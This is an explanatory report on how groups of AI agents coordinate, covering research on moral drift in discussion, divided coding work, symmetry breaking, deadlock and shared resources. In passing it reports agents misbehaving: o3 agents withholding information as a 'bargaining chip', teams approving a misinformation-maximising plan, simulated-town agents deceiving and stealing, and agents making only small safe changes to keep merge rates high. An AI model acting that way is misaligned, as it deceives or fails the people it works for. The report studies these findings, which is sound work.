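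Group members also wrote far more than solo agents before giving their final rating, and this longer reflection might have made them more approving. But Keshmirian and colleagues report on a conference poster that pairs of two different models were less approving than solo agents. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 0.74 times those of solo agents, compared with 1.34 times for pairs of the same model. Both kinds of pair held a discussion, so its length can't be the whole explanation.

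Groups of people become more utilitarian too. Researchers have proposed several reasons, including that groups pay more attention to consequences and that sharing responsibility makes the choice less stressful. For language models, Keshmirian and colleagues propose explanations that vary by model, such as giving less weight to moral rules or becoming more impartial between strangers and people one knows.

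The shift in the models' judgements is better supported than the accounts given of it. The evidence for greater impartiality is weak, because the paper describes an overall increase but its separate estimates are negative for five of the six models. Willingness to cause harm for a greater good rose in five of the six. The paper describes GPT-4.1 as a rule-follower that makes exceptions when the benefit is large, while the poster describes it as impartial.

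Another possible cause is that copies of the same model encourage one another. In a published example, two agents discussed whether a parent in wartime may give up one child when refusing would mean losing both. Their ratings, in order, were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and one of them then privately gave a 7. They had agreed on 5 by the third round but kept going, each praising the other's reasoning and wondering whether the score was still too low. Across the study, a program that labels emotions classified 12 per cent of solo arguments and 33 per cent of group arguments as approving. This fits the idea of mutual encouragement but doesn't explain why the agents moved towards approval rather than away from it.

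These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the verdicts can be judged for consistency but not for accuracy. The same model gives one verdict alone and a different one in a group, on identical facts. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument isn't a failing, but the direction of the change here depended on which model the other agent was running on, so the verdict partly reflected the make-up of the group.

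Developers can cancel or reverse the shift by mixing agents that reason differently about morality. On the poster, pairs in which both agents were told to reason from moral rules still became more utilitarian as they talked, while pairs with one rule-based and one utilitarian agent became less utilitarian. Before mixing agents this way, someone has to decide which verdicts the group should reach.

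## How agents divide joint work towards a shared goal

Agents that share a goal still have to divide the work. How much they gain from dividing it depends mainly on whether the parts are independent. Searching for security flaws is close to the ideal case, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't spoil another agent's search of a different file.

### A search that splits easily

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code. With both methods running on the model Mythos Preview, the results were:

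| | Tokens | Flaws found | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents with a forum** | 27 million | 266 | 9.9 |
| **Independent agents** | 6.5 million | 21 | 3.2 |

The agents with a forum found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but the two groups searched different code. The independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, while the agents with a forum could look anywhere and made about half of their finds outside the core. Without those finds, their rate is about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable to the independent agents' rate. The agents with a forum may still have a modest advantage, since this rate includes the tokens they spent outside the core, but 21 flaws are too few to tell.

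We should expect similar rates when the same model reads the same code and no search depends on another. The group's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. But the group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so there is no sign that it became more efficient over time.

The group found 266 flaws. The independent agents found 21, of which the group also found 12, so running both methods added only nine flaws to the group's total, although Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. Measuring the forum's contribution would require 45 agents that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate.

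### How dependence limits the gain

Suppose a project has ten parts that each take an agent an hour. If the parts are independent, ten agents can finish in one hour. If each part needs the result of the one before, ten agents take the same ten hours as one agent, plus the time they spend passing results along. If four of the parts form such a chain and the other six are independent, the project takes at least four hours no matter how many agents work on it.

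Parts of a task can also clash even if they can be done in any order, as when two agents edit the same function. The number of pairs of agents that might clash grows from 45 in a group of ten to 3,160 in a group of eighty. If any two agents' changes have a 1 per cent chance of clashing, a given agent's change avoids every clash 91 per cent of the time in the group of ten but only 45 per cent in the group of eighty.

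### Building a game with up to 80 agents

To test work with many dependencies, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version.

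Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that each group merged and how much agents worked on the same files. An agent's code sharing is the average proportion of its files that other agents wrote, with more weight on the files it wrote more of. It is 0 for an agent that never works on a shared file. If an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another, its code sharing is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

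Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the merged share fell steeply as groups grew. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but they avoided conflict by rarely working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

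A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence of coordination. Cursor's agents also avoided conflict when they skipped the hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Keeping to separate files can be fine, but the pieces still have to fit together, and every group's game was bad. They all ran too fast or too slowly for people and had baffling interfaces.

Instructions about organisation made little difference, whether groups were free to form their own teams, had a list of teams to form, or had one agent as chief executive handing out assignments. Identical agents that start at the same time may pick the same task.

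Token use per agent can start to rise in much smaller groups. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. In larger groups, total use and use per agent both rose. Eight isn't necessarily the most productive size, because token use doesn't measure what the agents built.

### Two features in one codebase

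In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to one agent or to two, to measure how much worse agents do when they have to coordinate. Each of the 652 tasks asks for two small new features in an open-source project, averaging 52 changed lines each. A combined reference solution shows that the two features can coexist, but their separate reference solutions conflict in 77 per cent of the tasks.

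In the paired condition, each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the project, but the two can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, with help from a small model on trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features and has to pass the same tests. The number of tasks completed was:

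| Model | One agent | Two agents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| **MiniMax-M2** | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Coder 30B** | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| **Qwen3 30B** | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Across all five models combined, pairs completed 46 per cent fewer tasks than single agents. This fits senior author Diyi Yang's statement in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that the best agents lose "nearly half their capability" when paired.

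The paper gives several other figures. Its main text gives a loss of around 50 per cent for the leading models, which is close to the 48 per cent loss for the top three together. An appendix gives 41 per cent because it sorts the tasks into ten levels of difficulty and weights each level equally, however many tasks it contains. The abstract gives an average loss of 30 per cent, which doesn't follow from the published counts. The best single figure is therefore 46 per cent, though it applies to models from 2025.

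### Why pairs of coding agents fail

Letting the agents communicate didn't help them complete more tasks. Pairs completed 17.1 per cent of tasks with messages and 17.6 per cent without, although some spent as much as a fifth of their steps on communication. Messages did reduce conflicts between the agents' edits. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of pairs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise.

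Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what the code should do. In one task, both agents had to add an option to the same function. They exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about files and line numbers. One agent said that its option should be off by default. The other agent also added that option to its version to avoid a conflict, but reported that it was on by default. Neither noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

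The researchers read 50 failed attempts and sorted the causes into three groups:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Expectation** | 42% | An agent hears what its partner will add, then writes code as if the addition won't exist |
| **Commitment** | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it finished, but the merged code lacks it |
| **Communication** | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

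These shares amount to 21, 16 and 13 cases in a sample of 50, so the order of the causes could easily change with more data. But most of the failures happened after the agents had exchanged the relevant plans or promises. Successful pairs tended to make commitments that left little to interpret, such as exact line ranges that both agents confirmed.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that models trained to distrust claims they can't check may struggle to rely on a partner whose code they can't see. The benchmark hides each agent's code from its partner, but in most software projects, a programmer can open a colleague's unfinished work. Agents that can do the same may struggle less.

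A further test on 46 tasks increased the number of agents. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each extra agent added one more feature, some of this drop would be expected, because more features had to work. If features succeed independently, a 68.6 per cent success rate for two features implies about 83 per cent for each one, which predicts 57 per cent for three features and 47 per cent for four. The observed drop is steeper, but the tasks came from only three sets.

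### The same models on six kinds of task

Coding in pairs is only one kind of joint work. In the latest version of their study, Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from three companies. They gave groups and single agents equal budgets. Independent agents worked alone, decentralised agents debated with one another, and centralised groups had an orchestrator. The table shows how each kind of group changed the success rate relative to a single agent:

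| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| **Web browsing** | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| **Fixing software** | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| **Planning in a game** | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On a sixth benchmark, which consisted of command-line tasks, independent agents gained 1.7 per cent and centralised groups lost 19.2 per cent. The average change across all the groups and tasks was −0.3 per cent.

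The two extreme cases, financial analysis and the planning game, fit the explanation based on dependence between subtasks. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation and a third studies the effects on operations. In the planning game, each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

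Communication also used up the token budget. Trials averaged 4,800 tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns and a decentralised group took 26.1, so the average per turn fell from about 670 tokens to about 180. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn. A developer could avoid some of this loss by paying for more tokens, if the benefit justified the expense.

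The study's rule of thumb is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But decentralised groups did better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time. The statistical term for the rule is also no longer clearly significant after correction for the number of terms tested. The term that remains best supported shows only that groups do better on tasks that single agents also do better on.

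With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the rule from the effect of dependence between a task's parts, because single agents did well at the planning game and poorly at financial analysis. A better test would use tasks that are equally difficult for a single agent and differ only in how much their parts depend on one another.

The latest version also qualifies the finding that errors multiply 17.2-fold in independent groups. That figure estimates, from records of the agents' token use, how much extra work coordination failures create. The groups' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

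### When helping costs nothing

Depending on others need not be a disadvantage if agents give one another what they need. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this with ten copies of a model over twenty rounds. The group holds 100 pieces of information, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. If every agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that an agent holds all four for a given task is about 1 in 19,000, so nearly every task requires help.

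A public directory shows what each agent holds. Agents can request and send without limit and at no cost, and a sender keeps its own copy. All agents are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, but each agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits. Helping others therefore costs an agent nothing, but it also brings no immediate reward.

The best policy is for each agent to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A request in one round leads to a finished task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or about 200 in all. A program following this policy finished 204 tasks, which serves as the optimum.

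To separate inability from unwillingness, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program makes all the requests, the main thing left to the agents is whether to send. When a program answers all the requests, the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The groups' shares of the optimum, in per cent, were:

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
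|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| **o3** | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 could request and submit almost perfectly, but its groups did badly whenever sending was up to the agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared readily but were poor at requesting and submitting. The two groups would need different remedies, but their scores in normal play don't show this.

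The agents' written reasoning supports the diagnosis for o3. Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39.3 per cent of cases for o3 and in none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip." This reasoning fits what the agents did, though it may not have determined their choices.

The diagnosis is less clear for o3-mini. In normal play its agents answered 94.6 per cent of requests, yet automating the requests cut their score from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent of the optimum. If automation had only removed an obstacle, it should not have lowered the score. The agents may have handled the many automatic requests differently from the fewer requests their teammates sent.

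Small changes to the set-up helped several models. A bonus worth 10 per cent of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the optimum. Explicit instructions on the best policy doubled GPT-5 mini's output. Yadav and colleagues describe such instructions as a remedy for inability, but the instructions included sending what other agents requested, so they may also have made agents more willing to send it.

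The study found no relationship between a model's general capability and its group's performance, but with only eight models, the correlation of 0.16 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The cases where groups of a less capable model did better are more informative. For example, o3-mini groups completed about three times as many tasks as o3 groups. A developer could test for withholding by putting one agent with scripted teammates, but testing the agent alone would miss the problem.

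### When dividing the work drops a constraint

A team can also complete its task but overlook a constraint on how to do it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting assignments and two software projects. The teams had assigned roles, and the software teams had a project manager, so not all of them were decentralised. In one software project, the agents built a news recommender that could get more views by recommending misinformation. In the other, they designed a policy for treating sepsis in intensive care that could save money by treating fewer patients.

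With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. For the consulting assignments, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the published principles that Claude's developer trains it on. The software projects used direct measures, such as the percentage of sepsis cases missed. The researchers designed the tasks so that the two goals conflicted, so the higher business scores and lower ethics scores partly reflect the same choices.

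Single agents refused more of the consulting assignments than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the single agents' lead in ethics scores from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale, so refusals explain only about a fifth of it. People who rated 74 of the proposals independently of the grading model gave the single agents' work an average ethics score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' work.

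Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how teams divided the work. An agent told only to produce financial projections had no reason to think about the proposal's effect on the public, while an agent working alone had to consider the whole problem. Some team members did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out the conflict.

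With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the teams' ethics penalty nearly disappeared in the consulting assignments (from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1) and in the sepsis project (from 0.154 to 0.007). It stayed at 0.142 in the news project because single agents and teams improved equally. The GPT models showed no consistent penalty. Dividing work therefore doesn't always make agents less ethical, but a model that does well as a single agent may not do well in a team. Repeating the relevant limits in every subtask is an obvious precaution, though it would need testing.

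### Training models together

Developers could train agents to coordinate instead of relying on instructions. Khatua and colleagues found that better prompts brought only marginal improvements, and they recommended rewarding coordination during training. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to achieve objectives together (Understanding AI, *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*).

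Understanding AI also reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents formed teams and divided the work unprompted in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. This is evidence that agents can organise themselves outside a test designed to measure coordination, but it doesn't show how much joint training contributed. Measuring that would require comparing how the same model performs on tasks like those in *CooperBench* with and without joint training.

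Agents built on recent models can still organise themselves badly. *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes an informal test in which 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

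What agents learn from joint training depends on the reward. If agents earn rewards for merged changes, they can do well by keeping to their own files, as the Opus 4.8 agents did. If all members share a reward for the finished product, an agent that contributed nothing earns as much as one that did most of the work. If the reward leaves out a limit such as avoiding misinformation, training could make a team better at ignoring that limit.

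Agents that train only with copies of themselves may also learn habits that other models don't share. *Understanding AI* describes a related risk, that outsiders could trick a collaborative agent into working against its user. *CooperBench* can pair agents running on different models, so researchers could use it to check whether joint training helps an agent work with an unfamiliar partner. To test for exploitation, they would need a partner whose instructions conflict with the agent's own.

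## What happens when similar agents make the same choice

Agents that share a goal can still get in each other's way by acting alike. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots and two charging bays, where both robots can recharge only if they choose different bays. If the robots are identical and see the same scene, whatever sends one to the left bay also sends the other there. In computer science, getting such agents to choose differently is called symmetry breaking.

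### Two agents and two slots

Suppose two copies of an agent must each pick one of two time slots without seeing the other's choice, and each picks the first slot with probability *p*. They separate if one picks the first and the other the second, which can happen in two ways, so the probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If they try again after every collision, the results are:

| *p* | Chance of separating in one round | Average number of rounds needed |
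|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0 | They never separate |

The collisions come from the agents having the same habit, so predictable agents can still avoid them if their habits differ. If one picks the first slot 95 per cent of the time and the other picks it 5 per cent of the time, they choose different slots in about 90 per cent of rounds.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a general limit. If *N* agents choose independently among *K* options with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

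(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

which they reach by making every option equally likely. For ten agents and ten slots, this is 0.04 per cent. The limit applies to any model, prompt or temperature that the agents share. Nothing similar limits their chance of all choosing the same option, which can be as high as 1. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds the corresponding pattern in games between two copies of a model. Identical reasoning helped in coordination games and stag hunts but hurt where the two had to choose differently, and knowing that the partner was a copy gave neither agent a reason to be the one that gave way.

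Models can recognise this problem and still fail to solve it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for a game in which two players try to pick the same one of five levers. Each player numbers the levers separately and sees the partner's choice in its own numbering. Opus noticed that if both players copy each other's last choice, they will keep swapping. Its rule was to start with lever 1, then switch to the partner's lever if that lever has a higher number than the player's own, and otherwise stay.

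Opus wrongly assumed that both players number the levers the same way, so that when one sees a higher number, the other must see a lower one. If their lever 1s are different levers, each sees the partner on a higher number, so both follow and they swap. Each then sees the partner on lever 1, so both stay. They remain on different levers as long as the numberings don't change between rounds. If each tossed a coin to decide whether to follow or stay, they would match after two rounds on average.

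### Anthropic's examples

Anthropic reports that when 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, 18 created a branch (a named line of changes in a code repository) called "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35 per cent chance of choosing the same name. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to each create something impressive, and more than half built ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still hit similar failures.

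A developer could have predicted much of this by giving one agent the same prompt thirty times and counting the answers. The shared habit is therefore a property of the individual agents, although it causes collisions only when they work together.

The stakes were higher in two other experiments. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In the other experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

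The agents in these two cases could have made the same choice and still done well, by all cooperating or all asking less often. Their similarity mattered because it made them all fail together. Suppose each of ten agents defects with a probability of 10 per cent. If they decide independently, there is one defector per round on average, and all ten defect once in ten billion rounds. If they always decide alike, the average is still one, but all ten defect in one round in ten, and cooperation collapses completely.

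The branch-name count comes from one early version of the game-building experiment, and the queue figures come from a single run. Anthropic doesn't say how often the joint defection happened. It had no mixed-model groups for comparison, so the examples show that the agents acted alike but not how much more varied the choices of a mixed group would have been. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different contexts and run on different models.

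### Deadlock among agents that need two resources

Agents that each need two resources can block one another completely. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both forks beside it to eat. At each step, it can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five grab their left forks at once, they are in a deadlock, because each holds one fork and needs another that a neighbour holds.

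The agents either moved simultaneously or took turns, and they couldn't communicate. The percentages of games that ended in deadlock were:

| Agents | Simultaneous moves | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 90 | 0 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 77 | 0 |
| **Grok 4.1** | 70 | 25 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 55 | 60 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 25 | 0 |
| **Random choice** | 13 | 0 |

With simultaneous moves, agents that chose at random had the fewest deadlocks, although GPT-5.2's rate isn't reliably different from theirs. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games, so the order of the models is uncertain. Claude groups deadlocked more often than the random agents but ate more, averaging about 14 meals in 30 steps compared with 9.

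Taking turns breaks the symmetry because each agent sees what the previous one did. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the remaining deadlocks to too much waiting, which made up about 36 per cent of Claude's actions in the games that failed. But the turn-taking figures are hard to interpret. Gemini groups had no deadlocks but averaged only 1.7 meals in 30 steps among five agents, while Claude groups averaged 2.3. Under the paper's definition, a game also counts as deadlocked if some agents miss their meal target by the end, and it is unclear how Gemini's games could have passed that test.

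Letting agents send one round of messages before each simultaneous move had no detectable effect on deadlock rates, which were 87 per cent for Gemini and 93 per cent for Llama with messages. With three rounds, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 games. In a single round, all agents announce their plans at the same time, and agents that reason alike may well announce the same plan. Further rounds let them respond to any differences between their plans. The agents did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time. Letting them remember the last few steps had no detectable effect.

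Deadlocks also became rarer in larger groups. Gemini's rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent when the group grew to ten agents. A deadlock occurs only if every agent holds exactly one fork, so a single agent that does something else can prevent it, and a larger group is more likely to contain such an agent.

### Whether mixing models helps

A developer might use several different models to avoid collisions. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) measured how differently mixed groups behave from groups of copies of one model. Seven models planned a fictional project, such as a food-delivery app, in a group chat. The prompt gave each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. Two other models labelled every message for traits such as leading, agreeing and giving technical detail.

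El Kandoussi then compared the agents' profiles by cosine similarity, where 1 means two agents showed the traits in the same proportions. Similarity averaged 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Showing the mixed agents one another's real model names raised their similarity to 0.77, and removing the prompt raised it to 0.89. Mixing models therefore produced varied behaviour only with some prompts.

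When the agents worked alone, 4.2 per cent of their messages showed at least one of the traits, compared with 64.3 per cent in mixed groups. El Kandoussi concludes that the differences arise from interaction, but the solo condition is a weak control because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with. The single-model groups also all used the same model, and the study measured how agents talked but not how good their plans were.

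The chats never required agents to choose differently, so the study doesn't show that mixed groups collide less. Mixing models helps little unless they favour different options. If one agent picks the first of two slots 95 per cent of the time and the other picks it 80 per cent of the time, they choose different slots in 23 per cent of rounds. That is more than the 9.5 per cent for two agents that both pick it 95 per cent of the time, but less than the 50 per cent they would reach by tossing coins. Yuan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that different models produce strikingly similar outputs.

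### Claude agents in a mixed town

Mixing models may also change how each agent behaves. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Emergence AI claims in its public account of the study that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town.

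The paper gives the percentage of actions that were punches, thefts or arson:

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | 0.04 |

The figure for Claude in the mixed town is based on three offences in 8,168 actions by two agents. One agent, whose role description included taking risks that other agents avoid, committed all three. The counts exclude intimidation. Agents needed influence, and the prompt in every town listed intimidation as one way to gain it, so Claude agents' use of intimidation is weak evidence that they learned it from their neighbours.

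Claude agents had also broken some rules among themselves. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims against the credit records and confirmed 18 cases in which agents in the Claude town pleaded poverty while they still had credits, more than in any other town. None of the 12 deceptions they confirmed in the mixed town was by a Claude agent. If the two Claude agents there had lied as often as those in the Claude town, they would have accounted for three or four cases. The counts are incomplete, but they point the opposite way from the company's claim.

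Grok's rate changed the most, falling in the mixed town, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the influence of more law-abiding neighbours. But the three Grok agents there had only three of the ten roles, while Grok agents had all ten in the Grok town, so the difference in roles may partly explain the fall.

Emergence AI ran each town several times but published detailed figures from only one run of each. It reports that the broad patterns recurred, without saying how many runs there were. In its public account, it also reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the offences in the paper's breakdown by agent add up to 237. The company builds agents for businesses, and according to the business news site Verdict, its chief executive used the results to argue for combining language models with mathematically verified safeguards. The company states in its public account that the findings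 are not causal claims about the models. Testing the claim about Claude would require many paired runs in which the same agent, with the same role, lives among copies of itself in one town and among other models in the other.

### Comparing the remedies

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the game with five agents and simultaneous moves:

| Change | Deadlocks (%) | Meals in 30 steps |
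|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90 | 4.4 |
| **Prompt: sometimes wait before grabbing a fork** | 0 | 8.3 |
| **Prompt: predict what your neighbours will do** | 5 | 17.6 |
| **Three rounds of messages** | 0 | 16.7 |
| **Prompt: even-numbered agents grab right first, odd-numbered agents left** | 0 | 22.0 |

Agents can avoid making the same choice by randomising, which needs no communication, but language models are poor at it. In the naming game, single agents that could choose any letter overwhelmingly picked A. Raising the temperature helps only partly. If a model picks the first of two slots 95 per cent of the time, doubling the temperature reduces this to about 81 per cent, and two copies then separate in 30 per cent of rounds. Having an ordinary program make the random choice is more reliable. Randomness also makes agents less likely to match when they need to, as Yuan and colleagues found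 when they raised the temperature.

Staggering the agents' starts lets later agents see what earlier ones chose, if they check. Starting ten agents a minute apart delays the last by nine minutes. That hardly matters in a 12-hour project, but it rules out the method for decisions that take seconds. The prompt to wait before grabbing a fork staggers the agents at random, which may be why it prevented deadlock but produced the fewest meals of the four remedies.

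Assigning roles keeps agents from making the same choice only if they know what each role should do. Yuan and colleagues had two agents try to collect eight balls in ten steps without communicating. When both reached for the same ball, neither got it. At a temperature of zero, no pair finished the task, even when the prompt called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower", because the labels didn't specify who should take which ball.

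Their remedy is a prompt that has each agent work out whether a target needs one agent or several, plan how to divide the work across the whole team, and take the part that fits its own role. For example, both agents might list the balls in the same order, with the leader starting at the top and the follower at the bottom. Across this task and two similar ones, success rose from 40.7 to 99.3 per cent. When both agents had to choose the same target, success rose from 96.7 to 100 per cent. These results are for a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and for a method the researchers designed themselves.

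Asking agents to predict their partner's choice was less reliable. It raised success to 72.7 per cent when the agents had to separate but lowered it to 86.7 per cent when they had to match. The similar prompt did better in the dining-table task, but it also included advice to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, so the improvement may not be due to prediction alone.

A shared protocol, such as the rule for odd and even numbers, produced the most meals and required no extra calls to the model. It also distributed the meals least evenly of the four remedies, possibly because the program gave any contested fork to the lower-numbered agent. Three rounds of messages made the distribution more even but took four to five times as many calls. If developers can foresee the conflict, they can write the protocol into the prompt. Otherwise the agents have to agree on one. Anthropic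 suggests a central forum for this but cautions that success depends on the agents' instructions, motives and willingness to collaborate.

Agreement may not be enough in the job queue, because an agent that makes requests more often than the others may get more of its own jobs processed. A request limit enforced by the queue's software would remove that advantage.

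## When agents of different users need the same resource

Agents that work for different users often draw on the same budget, calendar or queue. Even when each agent serves its own user sensibly, the users as a group can end up worse off than if one agent had served them all. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen measured this in 77 scenarios across four settings, with up to five models in each. Every agent in these scenarios has a user with a job to run, an appointment to get or a dinner to order, whereas many tests of shared resources have agents play for points.

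The main comparison is between a coordinator and a peer-to-peer team. For the two Claude models, the results as a percentage of the best possible outcome were:

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token budget** | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| **Merge queue** | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| **Clinic** | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| **Group orders** | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

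The first two rows show the value of the finished work, the clinic row shows the share of urgent patients booked in time, and the last row shows how often a group order honoured one user's request. The researchers plan to release all scenarios except the three merge-queue ones as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

### A token budget that runs out by default

In the token-budget setting, 4, 8 or 16 researchers have jobs that run overnight and share a limited number of output tokens. One scenario has four users and a budget of 100 million tokens:

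| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | Cost of not running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nadia** | 40 | 72 million | Gaps in the evidence for Monday's launch decision |
| **Viktor** | 10 | 54 million | Missing results in a paper's final version |
| **Omar** | 40 | 72 million | A thinner routine dashboard |
| **Rosa** | 2 | 90 million | None, since Friday is fine |

Every job starts automatically within 25 minutes and needs about 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, the jobs together use 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when most jobs are a third done. Unfinished jobs earn nothing, so treating everyone equally would waste nearly the whole budget.

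Omar and Rosa have said their jobs can wait, but cancelling all of those jobs still leaves 126 million tokens of demand. Someone then has to weigh Nadia's jobs against Viktor's. For example, the budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's. But each team agent starts with only its own user's account of what matters.

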